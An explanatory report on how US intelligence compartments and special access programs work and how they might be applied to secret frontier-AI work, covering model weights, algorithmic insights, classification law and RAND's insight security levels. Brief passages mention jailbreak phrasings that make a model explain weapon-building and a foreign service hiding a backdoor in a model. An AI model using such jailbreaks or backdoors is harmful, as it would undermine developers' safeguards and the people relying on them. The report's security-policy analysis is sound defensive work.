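# Special access programs and intelligence compartments as models for secret AI work

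## What compartments and special access programs are

The United States government divides its most sensitive secrets into compartments, each with its own list of people allowed to see the information. Two systems work this way. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) covers intelligence, and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, sets its rules. Special access programs (SAPs) mainly cover weapons, technologies and military operations, and the Defense Department runs most of them.

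Compartments exist because ordinary classification lets in a lot of people. In 2017 about 1.3 million Americans held a clearance for Top Secret information, the highest level, and a secret that so many people could in principle see is hard to keep. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) have a smaller version of the same problem, because foreign intelligence services want what these companies know and many employees work close to it. Compartments are probably the most fully developed method any large organization has for keeping a secret among its own staff. They have also failed badly more than once, so anyone who sets up or judges a secret AI program needs to know how they work before deciding how much to copy.

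### Levels, and the three conditions for access

American officials sort secrets into three levels by the harm a leak could do. Under the presidential order that governs the system, a leak of Confidential information could damage national security, a leak of Secret information could do serious damage, and a leak of Top Secret information could do "exceptionally grave damage". People in the field call information "collateral" if it has a level but no further access restrictions. The level is a poor guide to who should see something, because it reflects only the potential harm. A report on foreign submarines and a report on an agent inside a foreign ministry may both be Top Secret, though hardly anyone needs to read both.

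A person has to meet three separate conditions before seeing a compartmented secret. The first is a clearance, an official finding that the person is eligible to see classified information up to a given level. Investigators look into the person's past, and officials decide whether the risk is acceptable. A clearance stays with its holder from one job to the next, but it does not by itself give access to any particular file.

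Need-to-know is the rule that a cleared person sees a secret only if their work requires it. Under the Director of Central Intelligence's *Security Policy for Sensitive Compartmented Information and Security Policy Manual* (1995), whoever holds the information decides whether another person requires it for a lawful and authorized task. (The Director of Central Intelligence set the rules for SCI before the post of Director of National Intelligence existed.) For collateral information, the holder's judgment is often the only check on whether a cleared person sees a document. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) has a similar definition but ties the need to a "governmental function". A private AI company that borrows the rule will have to replace that phrase, presumably with the employee's assigned project.

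The third condition, the read-in, formally records what would otherwise be a loose judgment. Under the 1995 rules, an official first told the candidate in general terms what sort of material was involved, how it was protected, and what obligations came with access, without revealing the secret itself. The candidate could then raise reservations or decline. Those who went on signed a nondisclosure agreement, which required them to submit later writings for review before publication and which the government kept for 70 years. After they signed, officials briefed them on the particular systems they could now know about, how to check whether someone else was on the access list, and what to tell family and journalists who asked. When a person no longer needed access, for instance after a transfer, officials cancelled it and debriefed them.

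The conditions are independent of one another. Once an agency had found someone eligible without a waiver and had read them into one SCI program, any agency in the system could approve them for another without a new investigation. For each new program, though, their need for access still had to be established and they had to be briefed again.

The same rules had an in-between status called PROXIMITY, for people who worked beside the secrets but didn't have to understand them. They went through the full vetting and signed the agreement, but their briefing covered only what the documents looked like, so they could recognize and report any they saw by accident. A technician who replaces parts in a data center where an AI company trains its models is in much the same position.

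### How SCI is built

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) currently defines SCI, in *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013), as classified intelligence "concerning or derived from intelligence sources, methods or analytical processes" that needs formal access controls. The definition emphasizes how the government learned something. A foreign analyst who obtains an unremarkable satellite photograph of a harbor can still work out how much detail the satellite captures, and a government that learns its telephone calls are being intercepted will change how it communicates. The Director of Central Intelligence therefore told writers of finished intelligence to leave out details of sources and methods where they could, sanitize them where they couldn't, and generalize them as a last resort, so that the conclusions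 could be shared more widely.

SCI has three layers. The top layer consists of control systems, each for a broad kind of collection. A control system contains compartments, which can contain sub-compartments. Outside estimates put the total at between 100 and 300 compartments and sub-compartments in about two dozen control systems, though nobody without access can check the count. Some compartments admit very few people. The one for the hunt for Osama bin Laden reportedly admitted no more than 50.

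The structure shows in the line that officials print at the top and bottom of every classified document. Here is a notional one, which combines declassified terms:

**TOP SECRET//SI-G GUPY/TK//ORCON/NOFORN**

| Piece | What it is | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| TOP SECRET | Classification level | A leak could do exceptionally grave damage |
| SI | Control system | Special Intelligence: intercepted communications |
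| G | Compartment within SI | GAMMA: especially sensitive intercepts |
| GUPY | Sub-compartment within GAMMA | A codeword no longer in use |
| TK | A second control system | TALENT KEYHOLE: satellites and reconnaissance aircraft |
| ORCON | Limit on passing the document on | The agency that produced it must agree first |
| NOFORN | Limit on passing the document on | No release to foreign nationals |

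A double slash separates one kind of control from the next, and a single slash separates items of the same kind. A hyphen joins a compartment to its control system, and a space comes before the sub-compartment. Reading this document requires a Top Secret clearance and separate admission to each item in the middle part of the line. Someone who works on satellite imagery and holds TK but not GAMMA can't read it.

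People may store, discuss or process SCI only in an accredited sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), which can be anything from one room to a whole installation. Day-to-day administration is divided among agencies, despite the single rulebook. According to the Department of Defense's *Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) Administrative Security Manual* (2012), the Defense Intelligence Agency administers SCI for most of the department's components. The manual exempts the agencies that intercept communications, operate the spy satellites and analyze the imagery, because they control SCI under their own authorities.

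### How special access programs differ

The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) defines a special access program (SAP) as a system of security measures that exceed the normal protection and access requirements for information at the same classification level. Officials may create one only if it meets a legal test, which the next section covers. The extra measures vary by program and can include special eligibility reviews, polygraph tests and cover, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2013), a research group that has long followed government secrecy.

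The boundary between SAPs and SCI is blurry on paper. *Special Access Program*, from the reference site AcqNotes, describes the SCI control systems as perhaps the best-known intelligence SAPs, while ODNI calls its own programs controlled access programs. The Defense Department and ODNI have to coordinate to avoid giving two programs the same name. The practical difference is who is in charge. In the Defense Department, that is the Deputy Secretary of Defense, and a central office under a general, an admiral or a senior civilian manages the programs day to day.

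The department has also traditionally sorted SAPs into three categories by what they protect. The U.S. Air Force (1995) tied these categories to the annual budget reports to Congress. Acquisition SAPs protect the research, development, testing and purchase of new systems. Intelligence SAPs protect especially sensitive intelligence operations, and operations and support SAPs protect the planning and execution of sensitive military activities. Acquisition SAPs are the closest existing parallel to a secret AI project, because they hide a system still being built and the knowledge of how to build it.

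The 2024 rules put more weight on another division, based on how freely the department means to share. Joint Force Integration SAPs are for wider use across the armed forces, while Strategic Enabler SAPs protect capabilities that warrant tighter limits. Under the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), officials weighing a candidate's need-to-know for a Joint Force Integration SAP consider whether the person could help separate programs work together, but they must ignore this for a Strategic Enabler SAP. The same rules arrange all SAPs in tiers, with "umbrellas" at the top and compartments and sub-compartments below, so the word "compartment" is used for both SAPs and intelligence programs.

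SAPs also differ in how far the government admits that they exist. The government confirms the existence of an acknowledged SAP but keeps its details classified. The *Glossary Handbook* of the Defense Security Service, formerly the Pentagon's industrial security agency, gives the B-2 bomber and the F-117 attack aircraft as examples, and adds that the funding of such programs is generally unclassified. The public could know that the B-2 existed, but not how its skin absorbed radar. With an unacknowledged SAP, officials don't confirm the program's existence to anyone who lacks authorization. A waived SAP is an unacknowledged one that the Secretary of Defense has also exempted from the standard reporting to Congress, so only a handful of legislators and their senior staff learn of it.

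### Where the two systems came from

Both grew out of the need to protect technical advantages that would be lost if the other side learned of them. During the Second World War, British codebreakers read German messages that the senders believed were secure, and the British distributed the results, under the name Ultra, only to a controlled list of recipients. One careless remark could have led Germany to change its ciphers. American communications intelligence continued to use codewords and access lists after the war. In the mid-1950s officials created the TALENT compartment for photographs from the U-2 spy plane, and in 1960 they added KEYHOLE for satellites. The TK in the marking above combines the two names. BYEMAN followed in 1961 to protect the satellite agency itself and its operations. On the military side, President Nixon's March 1972 order on classification formally recognized special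 access controls. The best-known products of these military programs are stealth aircraft, which engineers developed in what people called "black programs". According to The War Zone's *Special Access Programs And The Pentagon's Ecosystem Of Secrecy*, by the mid-1990s the official label "special access programs" had replaced the nickname, and the category had widened from new hardware to intelligence and operations.

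### What a frontier AI developer has to protect

An AI company has several kinds of secrets, which leak in different ways. The most discussed are the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Others are algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make training or using a model better or cheaper; evaluation results, which show what a model can do and where its safeguards fail; and plans, such as those for the next training run, including its date and the computing power reserved for it.

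Weights are the simplest to picture because they are like an object, either one large file or a set of files that are useless separately. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and crosses a one-gigabit network link in a little over two hours. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's monitoring, and can retrain it not to refuse requests. A thief needs computers to do this but doesn't need to understand how the developer made the model.

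This makes weights dangerous to lose but in some ways easy to guard. Very few people need a copy, since researchers can work with a model by sending it requests. The file's size also helps defenders, because a terabyte leaving a building stands out in network traffic. However, every cluster of machines that serves the model must have the weights, so a company with many customers has many copies to protect. Still, protecting weights is mostly a matter of limiting what machines can do.

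An algorithmic insight has no such boundaries. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published the finding that a language model's size and the amount of its training text should grow in roughly equal proportion. Many developers were then building models too large for their data. The finding fits in a sentence, and it could save a great deal of computing power for anyone who hadn't known it. If DeepMind had kept it secret, an employee could have revealed it over dinner, quite possibly by accident, without touching a file. Nobody would have noticed anything missing, because the company would still have had the insight.

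Some know-how is harder to pass on. Keeping a training run going across many thousands of chips takes practice that people mostly get on the job, and a rival may have to hire someone who has it. But researchers' working knowledge can't be kept on a machine that only answers requests. They need it in their heads to do the work, and they take it with them to their next employer. Rivals may also discover the same technique on their own, which they can't do with a particular set of weights.

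Evaluation results and plans are closer to insights than to weights, since the important parts can fit on a page. For example, a tester may find a phrasing, perhaps fifty words long, that makes a model explain how to build a weapon. Unlike with a training technique, though, people outside the company, such as the officials who must decide whether the model is safe to release, may have good reason to ask for it.

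A company can protect what people carry in their heads in roughly the same ways the codebreakers could, by choosing whom to tell, recording who was told, and having them sign a promise of secrecy. Encryption and network limits protect notes and code, but they can't stop people from revealing secrets in conversation.

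## Deciding whether AI work should and can be made secret

Anyone who wants to put AI work behind access lists has to ask whether secrecy would do more good than harm, and then whether the law allows it. An official may have no power to classify a company's discovery, even if convinced that it would help China a great deal.

### Whether the work should be secret

Physicists once argued over whether to keep nuclear fission research secret. In 1939 Leo Szilard, one of the first to see that a bomb might be possible, pressed his colleagues to stop publishing so that German scientists couldn't use their results. Niels Bohr objected that secrecy must never enter physics, and most physicists at first agreed with him. The next year Enrico Fermi found that graphite might work in a reactor, and at Szilard's urging he did not publish the result. The German project relied on heavy water, which it never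 had enough of. Historians disagree about how much Fermi's silence contributed to that choice, since cost also counted against graphite in Germany.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, retold this story in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* to argue that AI companies were ignoring Szilard's warning. He estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year, so a rival that stole a year's worth of insights would gain as much as if it had tripled its computing power. By his rough estimate, American export controls on chips raise Chinese developers' computing costs by a similar factor, and the United States accepts large commercial losses to keep those controls. He thought the insights that American companies would build up before reaching human-level AI could be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power.

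He also thought secrecy was practical. Perhaps only dozens of people at a company need the implementation details of a particular breakthrough, so the company could vet and monitor them closely. Quantitative trading firms already do something like this, although their employees could give away the firm's edge in an hour's conversation. But he thought companies would need the government's help against a determined state, because the government can vet people intensively, threaten leakers with prison and draw on the expertise of the National Security Agency (NSA). He cited one unnamed security expert, who thought that if stealing the weights became China's top priority, only something close to a government project could push its chance of success below 10 percent. That estimate concerns the theft of weights rather than insights.

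Later proposals differ on how much the government should take over. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang replied in 2025 that rivals would notice an effort that large and might sabotage it. Sella Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a government-backed program to develop protection against the most capable states, the highest level (SL5) on a scale from the research organization RAND. He argues that companies underinvest in security because they bear only part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign intelligence service hides a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind competitors that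 don't.

Nevo wants the government to have security tools ready without necessarily using them yet. Agencies would develop tamper-resistant hardware and better screening, and build small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them. Full-scale secure data centers would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and public-private partnerships would operate them, much like the Energy Department's national laboratories. He argues that the program wouldn't by itself slow research, because nobody would have to adopt the tools immediately. Aschenbrenner's essays suggest a problem with waiting, since he expected extreme security to hurt companies more if they had to impose it all at once in a crisis.

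Nevo's plan also separates security from secrecy. A company can guard its weights against theft while publishing its safety research and telling the public what its models can do. Protecting weights therefore requires much less secrecy than keeping insights from rivals, and most arguments against secrecy are about insights.

The most serious argument against secrecy is that rivals may make the same discovery themselves. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining its training method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests, and published an account of its own method. The rediscovery may not have been wholly independent, because OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Even so, rivals who see that a method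 works have a better idea of where to look. A halt in publication can also alert them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American fission papers had stopped appearing, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project.

Aschenbrenner took up the related objection that security would slow American companies down. He answered that a country is better off with 90 percent of its normal pace and a real lead than with full speed and no lead, because thieves take everything. This comparison assumes that nearly everything leaks without strict security and that nearly nothing reaches rivals with it. Suppose instead, using invented numbers, that a rival would discover 40 percent of a lab's advances on its own, and that theft and gossip raise the total to 50 percent. The lab's lead then grows at 50 percent of its normal rate of progress. With perfect secrecy that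 slows the lab by 10 percent, the lead grows at 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 percent, of that normal rate, which is a small gain. If secrecy slows the lab by 20 percent, the figure is 48 percent, and the lab would have done better without it. If theft and gossip instead raised the rival's total to 90 percent, secrecy would be worth even a very large slowdown. The decision therefore depends on how much leaks and how much rivals find for themselves, and a company should try to estimate both before it restricts anything.

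Others think American companies could lose their secrets and still stay ahead by moving faster. Aschenbrenner disagreed, because China may be able to build larger data centers. He also argued that a country one or two years ahead could pause to make a dangerous system safe, while one only a month or two ahead would feel it had to race. But a lead improves safety only if the country uses the time for that purpose, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether it does.

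Secrecy can also make a lab lose staff. Researchers build careers on published work, and many at American AI companies are foreign citizens, who generally can't get clearances. Secret employers can still compete for talent. Stealth aircraft programs recruited excellent engineers who couldn't tell their families what they built, and trading firms keep good mathematicians by paying them well. But most of those recruits knew what they were joining, while a lab that became secret halfway through a project would be changing the terms for its existing staff.

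The loss of outside scrutiny is easiest to see in the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies, which are already partly hidden. The Intercept had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to see the contracts, and the suit produced more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted (Biddle 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Drawing on these records, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle 2026) reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says its contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast 2026, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*). Without the contracts, outsiders could not begin to compare the company's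 account with what the military had asked for.

Those requests were for ordinary contract records. The Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified information, so reporters would probably have learned almost nothing about a compartmented AI program. Officials can also publish less without classifying anything new. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that after President Trump ordered a new name for the Pentagon's AI office, experts urged it to tell the public as much as its predecessor had.

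Cleared inspectors and legislators can do some of the checking that supporters of secrecy would leave to them, but they are few, and they can't match the range of people who test a public model and find faults its developer missed. A reasonable compromise is to restrict information that a rival could use directly, such as weights, implementation details and working attacks on a model's safeguards, and to keep publishing the purpose of the work, its safety rules and the general results of testing.

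### The test for creating a special access program

If the government decides that some AI work should be secret, officials have to fit it into the rules for classified information, which come from President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order was still in force in late 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, issued new appeal procedures under it on August 17 (ISOO, 2026), and ISOO's list of notices through November 4 includes nothing that replaces the order.

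An official must first be able to classify the information at all. Under the order, four things must be true:

- The official has the authority to classify information in the first instance.
- The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
- The information falls into a listed category, such as weapons, intelligence methods, or scientific and technological matters relating to national security.
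- The official can identify or describe the damage that a leak could reasonably be expected to do.

Officials must leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need to classify it. They also can't classify information to hide wrongdoing, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, and they can't classify basic research that isn't clearly related to national security. The rule on competition could matter in AI, where secrecy that hides a company's method from foreign spies also hides it from American competitors.

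Unless the President authorizes someone else, only the Secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence, and their principal deputies can create a special access program. For programs about intelligence sources and methods, the Director of National Intelligence decides. The Secretary of Commerce isn't on the list, although the Commerce Department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main civilian office for testing AI models. The center would need the President's authorization, or another department to act for it, to get a special access program for its most dangerous findings.

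The officials on the list may create a SAP only if a statute requires one or if they specifically find both that the threat to the information, or its vulnerability, is exceptional and that the normal access rules for its classification level aren't enough to protect it. Frontier AI probably meets the first condition easily, since several foreign intelligence services have reason to want the technology. The second needs more thought, because officials would have to explain why Top Secret clearances, need-to-know and secure buildings wouldn't be enough. They could argue, for example, that a technique people can memorize is safer when fewer people know it.

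The order also limits a SAP to a "reasonably small" number of people. The few dozen people who know how a breakthrough works would easily meet that limit, but a company of several thousand probably wouldn't. Officials who wanted to cover a whole lab would do better to classify most of its work in the ordinary way and reserve SAPs for a few parts of it.

The head of the agency or the principal deputy must review each SAP every year and decide whether it still meets the requirements. This review will probably matter for an AI program, because a training technique that deserved exceptional protection in January may be in a Chinese paper by autumn. The added rules then take time and protect very little. However, publication by someone else doesn't automatically end the classification. Until an official decides to lift it, cleared researchers may be unable to discuss openly something their rivals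 already use.

### Research that a company pays for itself

Suppose an American lab, using its own money, finds a training method that halves the computing power needed to train a model. By Aschenbrenner's estimate of annual progress, the whole field takes about seven months to improve that much. The Defense Department learns that the lab has found something, and it wants to keep the discovery from China. Four legal routes might help, but most of them don't cover the method.

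| Route | What brings information under it | What it does to the lab's method |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | The government owns or controls it, or had it produced | Nothing, while the method belongs to the lab |
| Contract | The lab agrees | Whatever the lab agrees to |
| Atomic Energy Act | It concerns nuclear weapons or nuclear material | Nothing |
| Invention Secrecy Act | The inventor applies for a patent | Can forbid disclosure, if the lab applies |

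The method doesn't meet the executive order's ownership condition, because the lab paid for the work and did it for itself. Officials therefore can't classify the method under the order, however alarmed they are, and a SAP can protect only classified information. The order requires government contractors who produce something they think should be classified to protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. But the order's definition of "information" repeats the ownership condition, so this rule doesn't seem to cover a lab's private research just because the lab has a Pentagon contract for something else.

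"Control" is the vaguest word in the test, and the order doesn't define it. If the lab had developed the method in a government-owned data center of the kind Nevo proposes, government lawyers would have a better argument that the government controls it. The government can also classify what its own staff learn about private models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a June 2026 order, calls for a classified process to test models' cyber capabilities. The results could be classified even though the company owns the model and can run similar tests itself.

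Contracts are the most flexible route because the lab can agree to almost anything. The government could buy the method outright and classify it, but it would have to pay for what the lab gives up. A lab that spends $2 billion a year on training might save $1 billion with the method, and would want at least that much before accepting rules that kept the method out of its commercial products. A cheaper agreement would let the lab keep and use the method while promising not to publish it or share it with foreign partners. If the lab broke that promise, the government could sue or stop buying from it, but because the method wouldn't be classified, a leaker wouldn't face prosecution for disclosing classified information.

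Officials may, however, be able to classify improvements made under a government contract, because the lab produced them for the government. Suppose one of the same lab's researchers later improves the method further while training a military model for the Pentagon. She will still know the improvement when she returns to the commercial model. The contract should therefore list what the lab knew before it started and state who owns improvements, and the lab may need separate teams for military and commercial work.

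The Atomic Energy Act defines "restricted data" by subject, chiefly the design of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material, regardless of who owns the information. People often describe such data as "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. The executive order leaves such data to the Act. A way to train models more cheaply is plainly outside the definition. A model that could produce original warhead designs is a harder case because its weights might arguably contain restricted data.

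Congress could write a similar law for AI, but the nuclear example isn't encouraging. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, which its author had pieced together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the government can suppress private knowledge. Nuclear weapon design has few civilian uses, but a law that made AI training methods secret by subject would cover university courses and medical research, and companies would very likely challenge it as a violation of free speech.

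The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private inventions, but only through the patent office. The office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts a year and can be renewed. Inventors can ask for compensation, and those who disobey can lose their right to a patent and go to prison. If our lab applied for a patent on its method, the Pentagon could use this power the same month. But the lab has little reason to apply, because a patent would tell competitors how the method worked, and the lab would struggle to prove that someone was using it inside a private data center. AI companies can keep such methods as trade secrets instead, and the government then can't use the Act to restrict them.

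So the government mostly has to persuade the lab, and it can put considerable pressure on a company that wants its business. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in March 2026 the Pentagon named the company a supply-chain risk. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) reports that no American firm had received that label before. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the designation violated the First Amendment, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dispute was about how the military could use a model, but officials could apply the same pressure to a lab that refused to keep a method secret.

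### What the government has put on classified networks

By late 2026 the government had moved a good deal of AI onto its classified networks, almost all of it commercial models. Companies train these models for the general market, and the military then runs them on its classified networks. Classification protects the military's data, questions and plans, but it doesn't make the training methods secret, because the companies developed those elsewhere.

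In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and combat. Biddle reports that these contracts became the basis for tools now on classified networks. The records he obtained include one contract for OpenAI's deployment on those networks, but the government had not yet released the other companies' equivalent documents.

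On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to deploy their systems on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Impact Level 6 is the Pentagon's cloud category for information up to Secret, and Level 7 is generally understood to cover more sensitive material. Oracle soon joined them. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Oracle says its government cloud also serves Top Secret and special access program (SAP) environments. This shows that a commercial cloud can host SAP work, but not that any particular AI model runs inside a SAP.

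The terms for each company are mostly unpublished. Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks* cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose". Anthropic had refused to grant that kind of broad permission.

The military had depended heavily on Anthropic before the dispute. It used the company's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, Freedom Bunker reports, citing CNBC. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90 percent of the department's classified AI work had moved to other suppliers by September 10. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that users of Maven, a military data and targeting system, had switched to newer versions of ChatGPT and to xAI's Grok. Michael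 said relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute. On November 20 he said the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities", but he didn't claim that every copy was gone.

*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that most military staff use AI on unclassified networks, where the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT on August 31 after months of security testing. Even there, restrictions can slow work. One official told Vincent that a task that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home, because the official platform didn't let users build agents or connect AI to their inboxes. This is one person's estimate, and it concerns missing features as much as security.

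None of these records describes a frontier model that the government trained in secret, or a private lab whose research it placed in a SAP. The Pentagon would not confirm an unacknowledged program, so the absence of one from the contracts and announcements is only weak evidence that none exists.

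## Dividing the work into compartments

When officials or a company decide to keep some AI work secret, somebody has to write a document that staff can consult, listing which facts are secret and who may know each one. An engineer can't tell from a rule like "protect our training methods" whether she can mention a particular setting to a colleague on another team.

### Writing down what is secret

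The Defense Department's version of this document is the security classification guide. The department's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) requires officials who can classify information to enter each new decision in a guide, with the classification level and how long the information stays secret, up to 25 years. When time is short, an official can put the decision in a memorandum but must add it to the guide within a year.

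Everyone else works from the guide. An engineer writing a report looks up its facts there and marks the report to match, without having to judge how much damage a leak would do. The official who classified those facts may have to describe the damage in writing if, for example, someone challenges the decision or requests the report under the Freedom of Information Act.

The manual lists what officials should analyze before they classify information, including a system's performance, its uniqueness, the lead time it gives, its weaknesses, and whether the government can protect the information. This analysis would probably rule out classifying much of what an AI lab knows. For example, classifying a technique gains very little if rivals can work it out by using the lab's product.

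SAPs split their guides into three tiers, according to the Department of Defense's SAP security manual. One guide for the whole SAP system covers facts common to all programs, such as nicknames and the number of people involved. Each umbrella has a guide describing the compartments under it and, broadly, what they protect. Each compartment then has its own annex, with a table of specific items and their levels. An annex can't go beyond the scope of the umbrella guide, which should stop the people who run a compartment from gradually widening that compartment. Splitting the guide also makes any one part less useful to a thief, since a complete guide would list everything the program most needs to protect.

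Suppose the lab with the cheaper training method, from the previous section, had developed it under a Pentagon contract, so that officials could classify it. An invented annex might look like this:

| Fact | Entry |
|---|---|
| The lab is working on cheaper training | Unclassified |
| The new method halves the computing power needed | Secret |
| The techniques that make up the method | Top Secret, training compartment only |
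| The result of one failed experiment | Unclassified alone, Secret in a list of ten or more |

The last entry is an example of classification by compilation, in which officials classify a collection of items that are harmless individually. A rival learns little from one dead end, but with a full list it could skip them all.

A program protection plan covers the threats to these secrets and what the program will do about them. It lists the information and components that matter most, draws on intelligence about foreign spying, hacking and tampering with suppliers, and includes a cybersecurity strategy and a plan for working with counterintelligence officers. The program's manager and security officer sign the plan and review it every year.

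A SAP that tests or deploys equipment also needs a plan for recovering or destroying it after a loss, such as an aircraft crash. Nobody can recover a leaked training technique, so an AI program would do better to decide in advance who can declare a secret lost and lift the restrictions on it.

Officials have to review classification guides only once every five years, or sooner if the program changes significantly. That interval suits aircraft programs better than language models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), estimates that algorithmic progress halved computing needs about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is close to Aschenbrenner's estimate. At that rate, computing needs fall about 180-fold in five years, and the annex above would be out of date long before the five-year review was due. An AI program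 should probably review its guide every few months.

### Where to draw the lines

A guide lists the secrets, but somebody has to decide how to group them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this grouping as the central way to protect algorithmic insights. A company can try to make sure that no single laptop or person holds all of its insights, which it can't lock away on guarded servers as it can its model weights. Under the RAND scheme, a company sets security levels for weights and insights separately, so it might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights.

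Several properties of an insight affect how hard it is to protect:

- **Size.** A prompting trick fits in a few sentences, while a training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code.
- **Access.** The risk grows with the number of people who need the insight for their work.
- **Medium.** The same recipe may exist as code, as a document and as something its developers remember, and a thief needs only one of these.
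- **Observability.** Outsiders can see some ideas at work in the product, as with reasoning models, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace there.

How much an adversary would want the insight also depends on how well it transfers to other models and how long it stays valuable. Some techniques give an advantage for only weeks, and compartmenting them is hardly worth the administrative work.

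The RAND team suggests several possible boundaries between compartments but doesn't prescribe a particular set, since companies differ. A company could separate model architecture from data processing, research prototypes from finished systems, current capabilities from future plans, and general techniques from those specific to dangerous capabilities. Some of these boundaries would disrupt work more than others. People who design architectures and people who clean data can often do their jobs with limited contact, but engineers who turn prototypes into products have to understand the prototypes in detail, so a boundary between them and the researchers would probably slow work every day. The boundary around dangerous capabilities looks the most worthwhile, because a leak could do serious harm and relatively few people need the information.

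### RAND's five levels and one researcher's request

The RAND team built its scale from the judgment of twenty experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing. It also interviewed eight experts at greater length. Participants rated how feasible various attacks would be for adversaries of different strength and how well countermeasures would work. The team then compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strong. Its final catalogue contains 44 kinds of attack. The experts worried most about human intelligence, which includes bribing staff or just getting them to talk.

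The levels are based on informed opinion, not on trials against real attackers. That opinion comes mostly from security specialists, and the team lists only one participant with expertise in AI research. So the levels are probably a better guide to what stops thieves than to what researchers can tolerate.

Each insight security level (ISL) includes the measures of those below it:

| Level | Adversary it should stop | What separates the compartments |
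|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Nothing, as there are no compartments |
| ISL2 | A professional with a few weeks and $10,000 | Custom and managers' judgment |
| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Access lists, codewords and monitoring |
| ISL4 | 100 people with a year, $10 million and a state's help | Separate encryption keys |
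| ISL5 | 1,000 people with several years and $1 billion | Separate sites, staff and suppliers |

The team makes a weaker claim for ISL5 than for the rest. It thinks such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

To show how the levels work, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues invent a company called FrontierOrg. Its training team has a recipe, a combination of techniques and settings, that gets a model to a given capability with much less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen is on a different team, which chooses the training data. Her team is deciding what to work on next, so she needs to know how the recipe's savings depend on the mix of data.

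Without any precautions, she messages a colleague on the training team, who pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. She downloads it to her laptop. A thief now has to break into only one of those employees' accounts, and the company can't tell how many copies exist.

At ISL1, the company has sound ordinary security, including two-step logins and encrypted messages. Dr. Chen opens the training team's files and reads the recipe, as any employee could. Outsiders have a harder time getting in, but one stolen login still gives access to everything.

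At ISL2 the company adopts need-to-know as a custom. Dr. Chen can't open the files, so she asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team. The team head sends a summary of how the savings vary with the data and leaves out the recipe, because Dr. Chen doesn't need it for her decision. Adopting this custom may be the most valuable step in the sequence, and each request takes a few messages. At every higher level Dr. Chen still gets a similar summary, and the extra measures are meant to stop anyone from getting around the rule.

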